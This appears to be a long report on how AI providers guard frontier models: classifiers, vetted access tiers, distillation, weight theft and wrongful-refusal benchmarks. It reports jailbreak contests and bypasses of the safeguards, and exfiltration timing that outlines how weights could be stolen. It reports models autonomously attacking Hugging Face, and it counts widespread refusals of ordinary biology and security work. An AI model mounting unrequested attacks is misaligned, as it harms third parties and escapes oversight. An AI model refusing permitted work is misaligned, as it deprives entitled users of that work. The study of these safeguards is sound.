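A language model without refusal training writes questions that fit each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team then uses software to translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also adds harmless text so that the classifiers learn what not to flag. If a new danger appears, the developer can add a rule, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

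The output classifier has to decide before the answer is finished. It is itself a language model, and its training reduces

loss = λ L_text + Σ_t L_label(y, p_t)

Here p_t is the estimated probability, after the first t tokens, that the full answer will be harmful, and y is the correct label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). L_label grows as the estimate moves away from the label. L_text is the classifier's error in predicting the next token, and λ sets the weight of that term. The team includes L_text to keep the classifier close to an ordinary language model. Because the sum covers every token, the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer early.

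The team first tested a prototype in a contest with prizes of up to $15,000. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The most successful participant got six answers at full detail across all of their attempts.

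In a sample of prompts from the contest, the model with refusal training alone gave harmful answers to about 14 per cent. The input classifier reduced this to 2 per cent, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5 per cent. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a commercial product.

A second version, trained on the chemical-weapons rules, was much more practical. In the team's tests, automated attacks using methods absent from its training data succeeded 86 per cent of the time against a model with refusal training alone and less than 5 per cent of the time against one with the classifiers. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. The contest participants had not attacked this version, so the evidence for its security is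 weaker than the evidence for its practicality.

Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success is of limited use to a novice, because making a weapon takes many steps. In their illustrative model, an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting one at every step of a ten-step project is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. This calculation treats the steps as independent and leaves out second attempts and other sources of information, so it probably understates a persistent attacker's chances.

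### A cheaper system that judges both sides

In further testing, some attacks got past classifiers that judged the question and the answer separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the question. It was harder to evade but cost 50 per cent more to run.

The team then reduced the cost in two stages. It added a small classifier that screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones, about a tenth, to a larger classifier. Later it replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which reuses the activations that the main model has already computed:

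probability of harm = σ(W · activations + b)

As in the formula for refusal training, σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The developer fits W and b to labelled exchanges. The team estimates that such a probe needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. When the probe flags an exchange, a larger classifier also scores it, and the final score gives the two nearly equal weight. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

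The table compares the four systems. A vulnerability counts as serious if an attack got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073 |
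| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050 |

If the separate classifiers added about 24 per cent to the cost of running the model, as they did in Sharma and colleagues' test, the newest system would add less than 1 per cent. It refuses about one exchange in 2,000 on average across all users, but a chemist will probably be refused more often than most.

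The improvement in security is less certain. With only one vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand, above the 0.019 measured for the oldest system. The tests also differed in their prizes, questions and main models. Nobody in the contest found a universal jailbreak for the newest system in an estimated 1,736 hours. But experts outside the contest did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

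An attacker who gets past the classifiers may also get worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 during a difficult science test, and its score fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32.3 per cent with the other. They warn that, given the wide gap between the two results, attackers could find methods that lower its accuracy less.

### One model sold as two products

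Classifiers also let a provider sell one model with different permissions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products released on 9 November 2026 are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards and costs the same.

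When Fable's classifiers flag a request, the user usually gets an answer from one of Anthropic's Opus models instead. This is less frustrating than a refusal, but it is safe only if the Opus model and its own safeguards can handle the request. Anthropic also sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that a minor jailbreak may get an answer to one of these requests without getting an answer to a dangerous one.

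Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, were an early test of this arrangement. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

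Anthropic said that several less capable models could find the same flaws and that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Poireault (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often.

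Anthropic later loosened the safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent but still barred work in virology and toxicology. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the 85 per cent refers to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Fable 5.1 is also allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. Anthropic expected this and other changes to make the cybersecurity safeguards in its coding tool intervene about 60 per cent less often per session.

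### OpenAI's access tiers

OpenAI also grants wider access to customers it has vetted for cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Red is for organisations that also do authorised penetration testing or develop exploits.

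| Model | No Daybreak access | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
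| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Even an approved customer has to switch Daybreak on, and can't pass the access on to its own customers. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to have a paid account, verify their identity and use a physical security key, so that a stolen password alone isn't enough to use a verified person's permissions. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes how a company without Red approval can work with an approved partner, which uses the model on the company's behalf and keeps the access to itself.

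Relaxing one safeguard may make little difference if another still blocks the request. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with standard safeguards. Blue access removed the system's outer guardrails, but the figure rose only to 2.0 per cent because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6 Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95.0 per cent. This gap explains why OpenAI trained a separate model for Red customers. The requests tested are more suited to Red, so Blue may still be useful for ordinary defence.

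### Testing each layer separately

SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra in several configurations before its release in November 2026. One benchmark measures whether an AI agent can get around the screening that catches orders for dangerous DNA. With full production safeguards, every configuration refused every request. With the biology classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1 per cent of requests, although earlier models had refused all of them with their classifiers off.

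A version without biology safeguards scored 69.8 per cent on the benchmark, so the safeguards were blocking an ability the model had. The early version sometimes replaced a dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio accepts that this reduces the direct risk, but warns that the help could still apply to a dangerous sequence.

Testing only the finished product would have given a perfect result and missed the weakness. The weakness matters because an attacker may get past the classifiers, or the provider may switch them off for a trusted customer. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October and received updated configurations on 6 November. With its classifiers off, the updated model refused every request. However, a perfect score on a fixed set of requests is only limited evidence that the model would refuse someone who keeps trying new wordings.

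Strengthening the model's own refusals also makes trusted access harder to provide. Switching off the classifiers then gives a vetted customer very little, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model itself still refuses. The provider has to train a second model or find a way to relax the refusals only for approved accounts, perhaps with a mark like the one in Token Inoculation.

### When customers can fine-tune the model

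A fine-tuning service lets customers train the model on their own data, which can weaken one of the layers of protection, the model's refusals. Inspecting the data for dangerous material is not enough, because even harmless data can weaken refusals. In Łucki and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on harmless data also brought back unlearned knowledge.

The provider has an advantage because it runs the training and keeps the resulting weights. It can test each customer's version before serving it, and apply unlearning after the fine-tuning, as Li and colleagues suggested. If the model has a removable module, the provider could leave it attached during the customer's training and delete it afterwards, as Jin and colleagues did with instruction tuning.

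Separate input and output classifiers stay the same when a customer fine-tunes the main model, so they can still screen its exchanges. A linear probe is less dependable because it relies on the main model's activations, which fine-tuning changes. The provider would need to retest the probe on each customer's version and perhaps retrain it.

Little direct evidence exists on how well these measures work together. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers only on a chatbot with preset questions. Hossain and colleagues' attack with 2 per cent harmful data tested only the models' own refusals. Until someone tests the measures together, a cautious provider has good reason to offer fine-tuning only on less capable models or only to vetted customers.

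### What a provider can change later

The main advantage of these controls over removal is that the provider can revise them. If a developer filters too much virology out of the training data, it has to train the model further to put the knowledge back. Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards within three weeks of release and loosened its biology safeguards about five weeks after that. A provider can also revoke access for one account or, as happened in June, for everyone.

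A provider can also audit what people do. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, customers must by default let the company keep their exchanges for 30 days for safety monitoring. Many companies and laboratories don't want a supplier to hold confidential work, so Anthropic is introducing a system that stores these records in the customer's own cloud. Automated checks still run on the records, but Anthropic says the customer does any human review by default. This protects confidential research, but a dishonest organisation would be reviewing its own conduct, and only the automated checks could catch it.

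These controls depend on the provider running them carefully. In the contest to break Anthropic's prototype classifiers, an apparent universal jailbreak turned out to come from a programming mistake that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A provider may also loosen its safeguards too far because customers complain or a competitor refuses less.

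Vetting users also does not prevent a model from doing harm that nobody requested. Fortune (2026) reported that models OpenAI was testing in July had, on their own, planned and carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges that running models with fewer safeguards increases the risk from both such behaviour and misuse.

Finally, the controls protect the knowledge only while the weights stay secret. The account checks, separate classifiers and logs run on the provider's computers, so a copied model comes without them. Since Fable and Mythos are the same model, anyone who stole Fable's weights would also have the model that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. The model's own refusals would remain, but a little fine-tuning can usually remove them.

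## Copying through outputs and theft of the weights

Even if a provider keeps its weights secret, anyone with an account can save the model's answers and train another model on them, copying much of what the original can do. The copy is approximate and based only on what the service's safeguards let through. Stealing the weight files gives an exact copy, including everything the model would have refused to write. Some arrangements that work well against copying through outputs do almost nothing against theft of the weights.

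### Training one model on another's answers

In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). There are two main ways to do it. In sequence distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher has written, just as it would on any other text:

loss = − Σ log p_student(token t | earlier tokens)

In logit distillation, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token:

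loss = Σ KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student)

Training a student model on the teacher's token probabilities conveys far more information per token than training it on the teacher's text, because the probabilities also show how likely the teacher was to write something else. Customers of a hosted model usually see only the text, so outsiders mostly have to train on that.

If a model refuses to explain how to enhance a virus, its saved answers contain no virology. The evidence suggests that suppressed knowledge mostly doesn't pass to a student indirectly either. When Lee and colleagues copied unlearned models into fresh ones, even logit distillation passed on little of the removed subject, though the result depended on how well the teacher had suppressed it. In their arithmetic experiment, one teacher still got 6.8 per cent of the problems it was meant to unlearn right, compared with 1.3 per cent for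 another. Distilling the first gave less protection against retraining.

A teacher model can pass on knowledge it isn't hiding through answers on other subjects. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small teachers on questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, then trained students on the teachers' answers to ordinary, unrelated instructions. The students' average score rose from 26.3 to 31.1 per cent. It rose to 29.4 per cent when the students trained only on number sequences the teachers had written.

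These gains are small. One teacher's score had risen from 24.2 to 56.6 per cent, but a student of the same size trained on that teacher's ordinary answers reached only 27.3. One student trained on number sequences from a teacher that had never seen the test also improved, and training on sequences from the teacher with the test knowledge raised the score by only another 1.5 points, or three questions out of 198. Students and teachers also came from the same model families. Earlier research that Mansurov and colleagues cite found that traits pass through number sequences only when student and teacher share a base model, so a rival company starting from its own model probably couldn't learn much this way.

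The same study tested a conditional behaviour, which is closer to a password lock. The teachers refused almost every request that contained a secret trigger and answered normally otherwise. Students trained on the teachers' text refused about 1 per cent of triggered requests, while students trained on the teachers' probabilities for ordinary instructions refused 57.5 per cent. A provider that uses a key therefore has a reason to hide those probabilities from customers, although the trigger in this study caused refusals rather than unlocking knowledge.

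Abilities are harder to contain than facts. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) that an open-weight model trained on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 40 per cent of its gap with an unrestricted leading model on dangerous chemistry tasks. Classifiers that judge each answer separately can't prevent this, because no single answer is dangerous.

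### The Moonshot allegation

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of covertly distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot had released Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, the week before. CyberScoop noted that Kratsios gave no details of how the government knew. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

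Three US security agencies repeated the accusation in an advisory on 8 September. They stated that Moonshot extracted data from Fable 5 to train K3, and named five other Chinese companies, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). None of the six companies replied to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's Commerce Ministry had rejected the original accusation as lacking any evidence and said that many US companies distil Chinese models, according to CSET's translation of its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

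Anthropic has published the most detailed account, though it is a party to the dispute and competes with Moonshot. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot after matching data about the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. A later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), adds more than 23 million exchanges between May and July. In that report, Anthropic accuses Moonshot of secretly passing its own customers' questions to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and saving some of the answers for training.

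However, this account describes the campaigns as aimed at Anthropic's Opus models and doesn't mention Fable in Moonshot's case. The public evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that Fable in particular helped train K3.

*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee who mocked the idea that the company had trained a leading model in the 15 days between Fable's release on 1 July and K3's. Fable had also been available for about three days in June, before Anthropic suspended it. Even with those extra days, the time was far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but it might have been long enough to add some of Fable's answers in a last round of fine-tuning. The timing argument also doesn't apply to the Opus exchanges, which began earlier.

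### Did classifiers keep hacking skills out of Kimi K3?

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why K3's abilities are uneven. K3 did well on general tests but scored 32.2 per cent on a test of exploiting browser flaws, compared with 76.2 per cent for the leading US models. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain a lot of programming but little about exploits.

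If this is right, service-side controls limit what people can copy as well as what they can ask. But the explanation assumes that distillation from Claude was important to K3, which Moonshot's defenders dispute. K3 could also be weaker because Moonshot trained it less on such tasks. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did even worse on the same test. To test the explanation properly, researchers would train two copies of the same student model, only one of them on the teacher's answers about exploits, and compare the results.

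More direct evidence comes from Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu researchers tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up after its safeguards made the results worse. They then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Classifiers seem to have protected Fable, but they didn't stop Zhipu from looking for the same skills in other models.

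Anthropic also reports from its own research that a distilled model can help people reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the saved exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects. It attributes this to general reasoning ability, which improves performance on nearly every task. The company doesn't describe the experiments behind this claim, but the claim fits the chemistry result. Distillation doesn't copy the teacher's classifiers or account checks, so the student's developer decides which safeguards to add.

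Providers can make copying harder by limiting suspicious accounts, checking identities and hiding the model's detailed reasoning. The US advisory also recommends giving suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would have no way of knowing its answers were worse. This could be dangerous for a laboratory that relies on them.

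Vetted access creates a further risk, because an approved customer can save answers that the public never sees. The campaigns Anthropic described often used login credentials stolen from legitimate companies. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, its product for vetted organisations, but a thief with a vetted laboratory's credentials could collect restricted answers without stealing the weights.

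### Who might steal the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of security. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that a developer's defences could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
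| 4 | Leading state agencies on routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies on top-priority operations |

Developers have aimed well below the top of this scale. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommended roughly level 2 for models that could significantly help someone make biological weapons. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop sophisticated attackers outside governments, but did not claim to stop the most capable states or sophisticated insiders. Among other measures, it required two people to approve access to the weights and limited how fast data could leave the computers that held them.

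Insiders have taken AI secrets before. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### What a thief gets

The table compares what an outsider could obtain from the public version of a model under each arrangement. It assumes that the outsider has no key and doesn't find another copy.

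| Arrangement | By copying answers | By stealing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, prompt keys and classifiers | General ability and few of the withheld facts | All of the knowledge, after little or no further training |
| Secret swaps, as in a Tiered Language Model | General ability | All of the knowledge, but locked unless the thief gets or breaks the key |
| Unlearning | General ability and mostly wrong answers on the subject | Most of the knowledge, after brief fine-tuning |
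| Data filtering | General ability | What the filter missed |
| Core without its module | General ability | What the core learned about the subject in training |
| Model without its store | General ability | What the model memorised anyway |

Refusals and classifiers have the largest gap between the two columns. They can withhold virology answers from users, but the knowledge is still in the weights, so anyone who steals the file gets all of it. Unlearning has a similar gap, because it holds up much better against prompts than against fine-tuning. The gap is small for filtering, though a thief would still get a working model without having to train one, and could then try to teach it the missing subject.

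Whether a thief gets the dangerous knowledge depends largely on which file they steal. A developer may keep a complete original beside an unlearned model, and a hosted model trained with GRAM may have all its modules attached. Training also produces intermediate copies, and a backup made before unlearning still contains the knowledge.

### How long it takes to copy

Model files are very large, and a limit on outgoing data makes them slow to steal. CyberScoop gives the size of Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion parameters. A model of that size would take up 1.4 terabytes if each parameter were stored in four bits. If the computers that hold it can send out at most one megabyte a second, the copying time is

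1.4 × 10^12 bytes / 10^6 bytes per second = 1.4 million seconds ≈ 16 days

The limit leaves plenty of room for ordinary use, because text is so compact. One megabyte is about 250,000 tokens of English.

Separating the dangerous knowledge from the rest of the model leaves much less data to steal. The table applies the same limit to a module 1 per cent of the model's size and to two other secrets from earlier sections, a collection of papers and a key. The size of the collection is based on the amount of virology text that Roland and colleagues used, at about four bytes per token. The size of the key is El Feghali and colleagues' estimate for a model with 100 billion parameters.

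| Secret | Size | Time at one megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 1.4 terabytes | 16 days |
| Virology module | 14 gigabytes | 4 hours |
| Collection of virology papers | 160 megabytes | under 3 minutes |
| Key to a Tiered Language Model | 266 kilobytes | about a quarter of a second |

A longer transfer gives the developer more time to notice the theft. Suppose the security team has a 10 per cent chance of detecting the transfer on any given day. The chance of catching the thief is about 82 per cent over the 16 days needed to copy the whole model, but less than 2 per cent over the four hours needed to copy the module. A thief might also use only a hundredth of the permitted rate to hide among ordinary traffic. Copying the module would then take 16 days, and copying the whole model would take more than four years.

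A limit on outgoing data does not stop someone from carrying the files out. The module can fit on a memory stick and the entire model on a pocket-sized drive, so a developer worried about insiders also has to control who has physical access to the machines.

The small size also helps the defender. The general model has to run on many internet-connected computers because millions of people use it. Only a few laboratories need the virology module, so the developer can keep it on separate machines, attach it only for approved sessions and store it offline the rest of the time. A module is also useless without the core it was trained with, so a thief who takes only the module still has to spend 16 days copying the core. But if the developer has already released the core as an open-weight model, the four-hour theft of the module is enough to rebuild the complete model.

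## What each arrangement costs legitimate users

Attackers are rare, so nearly everyone affected by a safeguard is a legitimate user. Suppose a provider receives ten million biology requests, one in 100,000 of them malicious, and its classifier wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the legitimate ones. The classifier would then block about 50,000 legitimate requests and at most 100 malicious ones.

malicious requests = 10,000,000 / 100,000 = 100

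legitimate requests blocked = 9,999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000

Even if the classifier stops all 100 malicious requests, it also blocks 50,000 legitimate ones, or 500 for each malicious request. With a tenth of the error rate, it would still block 50 for each. If every wrongful block wastes ten minutes of someone's time, 50,000 of them waste about 8,300 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. A provider might reasonably accept that to prevent one serious attack, but most of the 100 malicious requests would probably never have led to an attack, and a determined attacker can reword a blocked request and try again.

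The average also doesn't show who gets wrongly blocked. Suppose virologists send 100,000 of the ten million requests and receive half of the wrongful blocks. The classifier then wrongly blocks a quarter of their requests, but only about 0.25% of everyone else's.

### Wrongful refusals in biology

bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small comparison from September by two researchers, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick. Quick, a molecular biologist, wrote a question about clinical metagenomics, which identifies microbes in patients' samples from their DNA. It asked how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, helps to remove the human DNA first. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Quick graded the other models' reports and gave the four open-weight models between 60 and 85 per cent, depending on the model and its settings. The older Claude Opus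 5 got 75. One of the two best reports, from DeepSeek V4 Pro, cost five cents and took three and a half minutes. This is a single prompt, graded by the person who wrote it, so it can't show how often Opus 5.5 refuses such work.

Larger measurements from 2026 confirm that some models refuse a lot of ordinary biology, though the measurements differ on how much. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, such as designing a molecule that binds tightly to a protein. Each task has three versions that differ only in the protein, which comes from a human, from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, or from the most tightly controlled group of pathogens and toxins. The table shows the percentage of attempts that six of the 19 models refused.

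| Model | Human protein | Dangerous pathogen | Most tightly controlled group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 91.5 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

Grok 4.20 best distinguished the harmless tasks from the riskiest ones. Refusals of harmless tasks more than doubled from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, although Opus 4.6 already refused every task in the riskiest group and left no room for improvement there. Refusing all of the riskiest tasks isn't purely a success, because those prompts also describe plausible research. Thirteen of the 19 models refused 6 per cent or less of the human-protein tasks, but eleven of them also refused fewer than a fifth of the riskiest ones.

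*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents longer tasks, most of them with data files to analyse. It includes 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a concealed hazard. One routine task, similar to antivenom research, asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin. One hazardous task asks for help producing an unnamed protein that can be recognised as toxic only from its sequence in an attached file.

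Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent on the concealed hazards. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often. The comparison puts the safeguards at a disadvantage, because the team kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous tasks while the routine tasks are full of them. But a real attacker would also avoid those words.

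Most of these refusals came from the providers' filters. The filter on GPT-5.5 blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4 per cent. It isn't known whether the model would have helped with the blocked tasks, because they never reached it. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* was also written by people with a stake in the question. One of them, Patrick Boyle, says in the paper that using leading models for bioengineering is a daily frustration. For safety reasons, the team has published only two of the 107 tasks, so most outsiders can't judge how routine the others are.

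*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer wrongful refusals. The researchers put 144 harmless questions to 52 models, and most of the models answered more than 98 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered the fewest, at 76.3 and 78.7 per cent, and the questions they refused were mostly on topics close to dangerous ones.

Opus 4.7 refused about a fifth of the harmless prompts in BioTIER and three-quarters of those in RefusalBench. The prompts probably explain most of the gap, since BioTIER's harmless questions are mostly short and conceptual, while RefusalBench asks for detailed design work. A student is likely to see a refusal rate closer to BioTIER's, and a protein engineer one closer to RefusalBench's.

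All these rates go out of date quickly. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, it refused 73.5 per cent of dangerous prompts, up from 45.5 per cent in its first test. Its results on harmless questions changed by no more than about two points, so tighter safeguards don't always hinder ordinary users much.

Sometimes a provider knowingly blocks many legitimate requests. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a test published anonymously on the web soon after the model's launch, used 120 ordinary exam questions. The safeguards blocked 43 of them, including all 15 in high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. They blocked none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The anonymous test is weak evidence, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company deliberately launched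 the model with almost all biology blocked. Its reason was that building a more precise classifier first would have delayed access for everyone by weeks or months. The August update removed most of these blocks, but Anthropic says that Fable 5 is still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Refusals are more disruptive when an agent works alone. A person can reword a question, but Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step of an automated pipeline ends the whole run. If a pipeline has ten steps and the model wrongly refuses each one 5 per cent of the time, only about 60 per cent of runs finish. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes relying on the company's Codex agent to work overnight before a deadline. The agent stopped and displayed a notice that eligible researchers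 could apply for trusted access. A badly timed refusal can also affect people other than the user. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

### Wrongful refusals in security work

People who defend computer systems have to discuss attacks, so their requests resemble an attacker's. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a US competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 per cent, counting deliberately vague answers as refusals. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests for help hardening a system (closing off its weak points) and 34.3 per cent of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5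 per cent of requests that contained a word such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 per cent of the rest.

The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which students said they were authorised, and 11.6 per cent of the rest. When the team removed the statement from those requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent. Such a claim deserves little weight, because an attacker can make it too. It makes more sense for the provider to verify the user's account and relax the safeguards for that account.

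The three models in this study date from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products. Today's restrictions still affect defenders, though. Security teams have legitimate reasons to do penetration testing and scan compiled programs for flaws, but Anthropic redirects requests for both from Fable 5.1 to its Opus models.

### Who bears the cost

Refusals and classifiers most affect people whose work is close to the dangerous part of a subject. Those users at least know that the model has refused, and many can switch to another model, as Quick could have done with Opus 5.

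Filtering and unlearning affect everyone who needs the subject, including people who would never have triggered a classifier. Users may also get no warning. In Lee and colleagues' test with written answers, the original model answered 34.3 per cent of ordinary virology questions correctly, compared with 24.7 per cent after unlearning with RMU and 5.4 per cent after NPO. It refused none of these questions after either treatment, so a student would have received more wrong answers. With Token Inoculation, the model answered 29.5 per cent correctly, and many of its failures were refusals, so a student would at least have known to look elsewhere. The public loses about as much from deleting a module as from filtering, though a vetted laboratory keeps the knowledge.

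Vetting shifts the burden to people without a recognised institution. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, and chose the first participants in its life-sciences programme together with the US government. A small laboratory abroad or a retired virologist may have just as good a reason to request access, but will find it harder to prove. Unlike a two-person start-up, a large company also has staff to handle applications and security requirements.

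An external store is slower, because the model has to pause for each lookup. If a lookup takes a twentieth of a second and an answer needs 40 of them, the user waits an extra two seconds. That hardly matters in a chat, but it adds up for an agent that writes thousands of answers. More seriously, a field team without internet access can't use a store on the provider's computers, and neither can a hospital that keeps its data off outside servers. The provider could give them a copy of the database, but would then lose control over who reads it.

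### Does a model have to know a hazard to refuse it well?

Removing knowledge could have a further cost if it made the model's refusals less precise. Lee and colleagues think it does, and tested the idea with Token Inoculation, which ties hazardous answers to a mark that only the provider can insert. They measured how selective the refusals were:

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on harmless questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions)

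A model scores 0.75 if it refuses 80 per cent of hazardous questions and 20 per cent of harmless ones, and 0 if it refuses both at the same rate.

The team trained the same model repeatedly, varying the share of marked hazardous answers in its training data that were correct from 30 to 100 per cent. Over 24 runs, the versions that knew more of the hazardous material when given the mark also tended to refuse more selectively. The rank correlation was 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match between the two rankings. It was 0.68 in a version of the experiment with longer written answers.

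This moderately supports the idea, but every version had already been trained on the hazardous papers, so the experiment didn't include a model that had never learned the subject. Training on wrong answers may also have made the refusals less precise for some other reason.

Rathi and Radford took models with 1.8 billion parameters, some with medical text filtered out of their training data, and trained them to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

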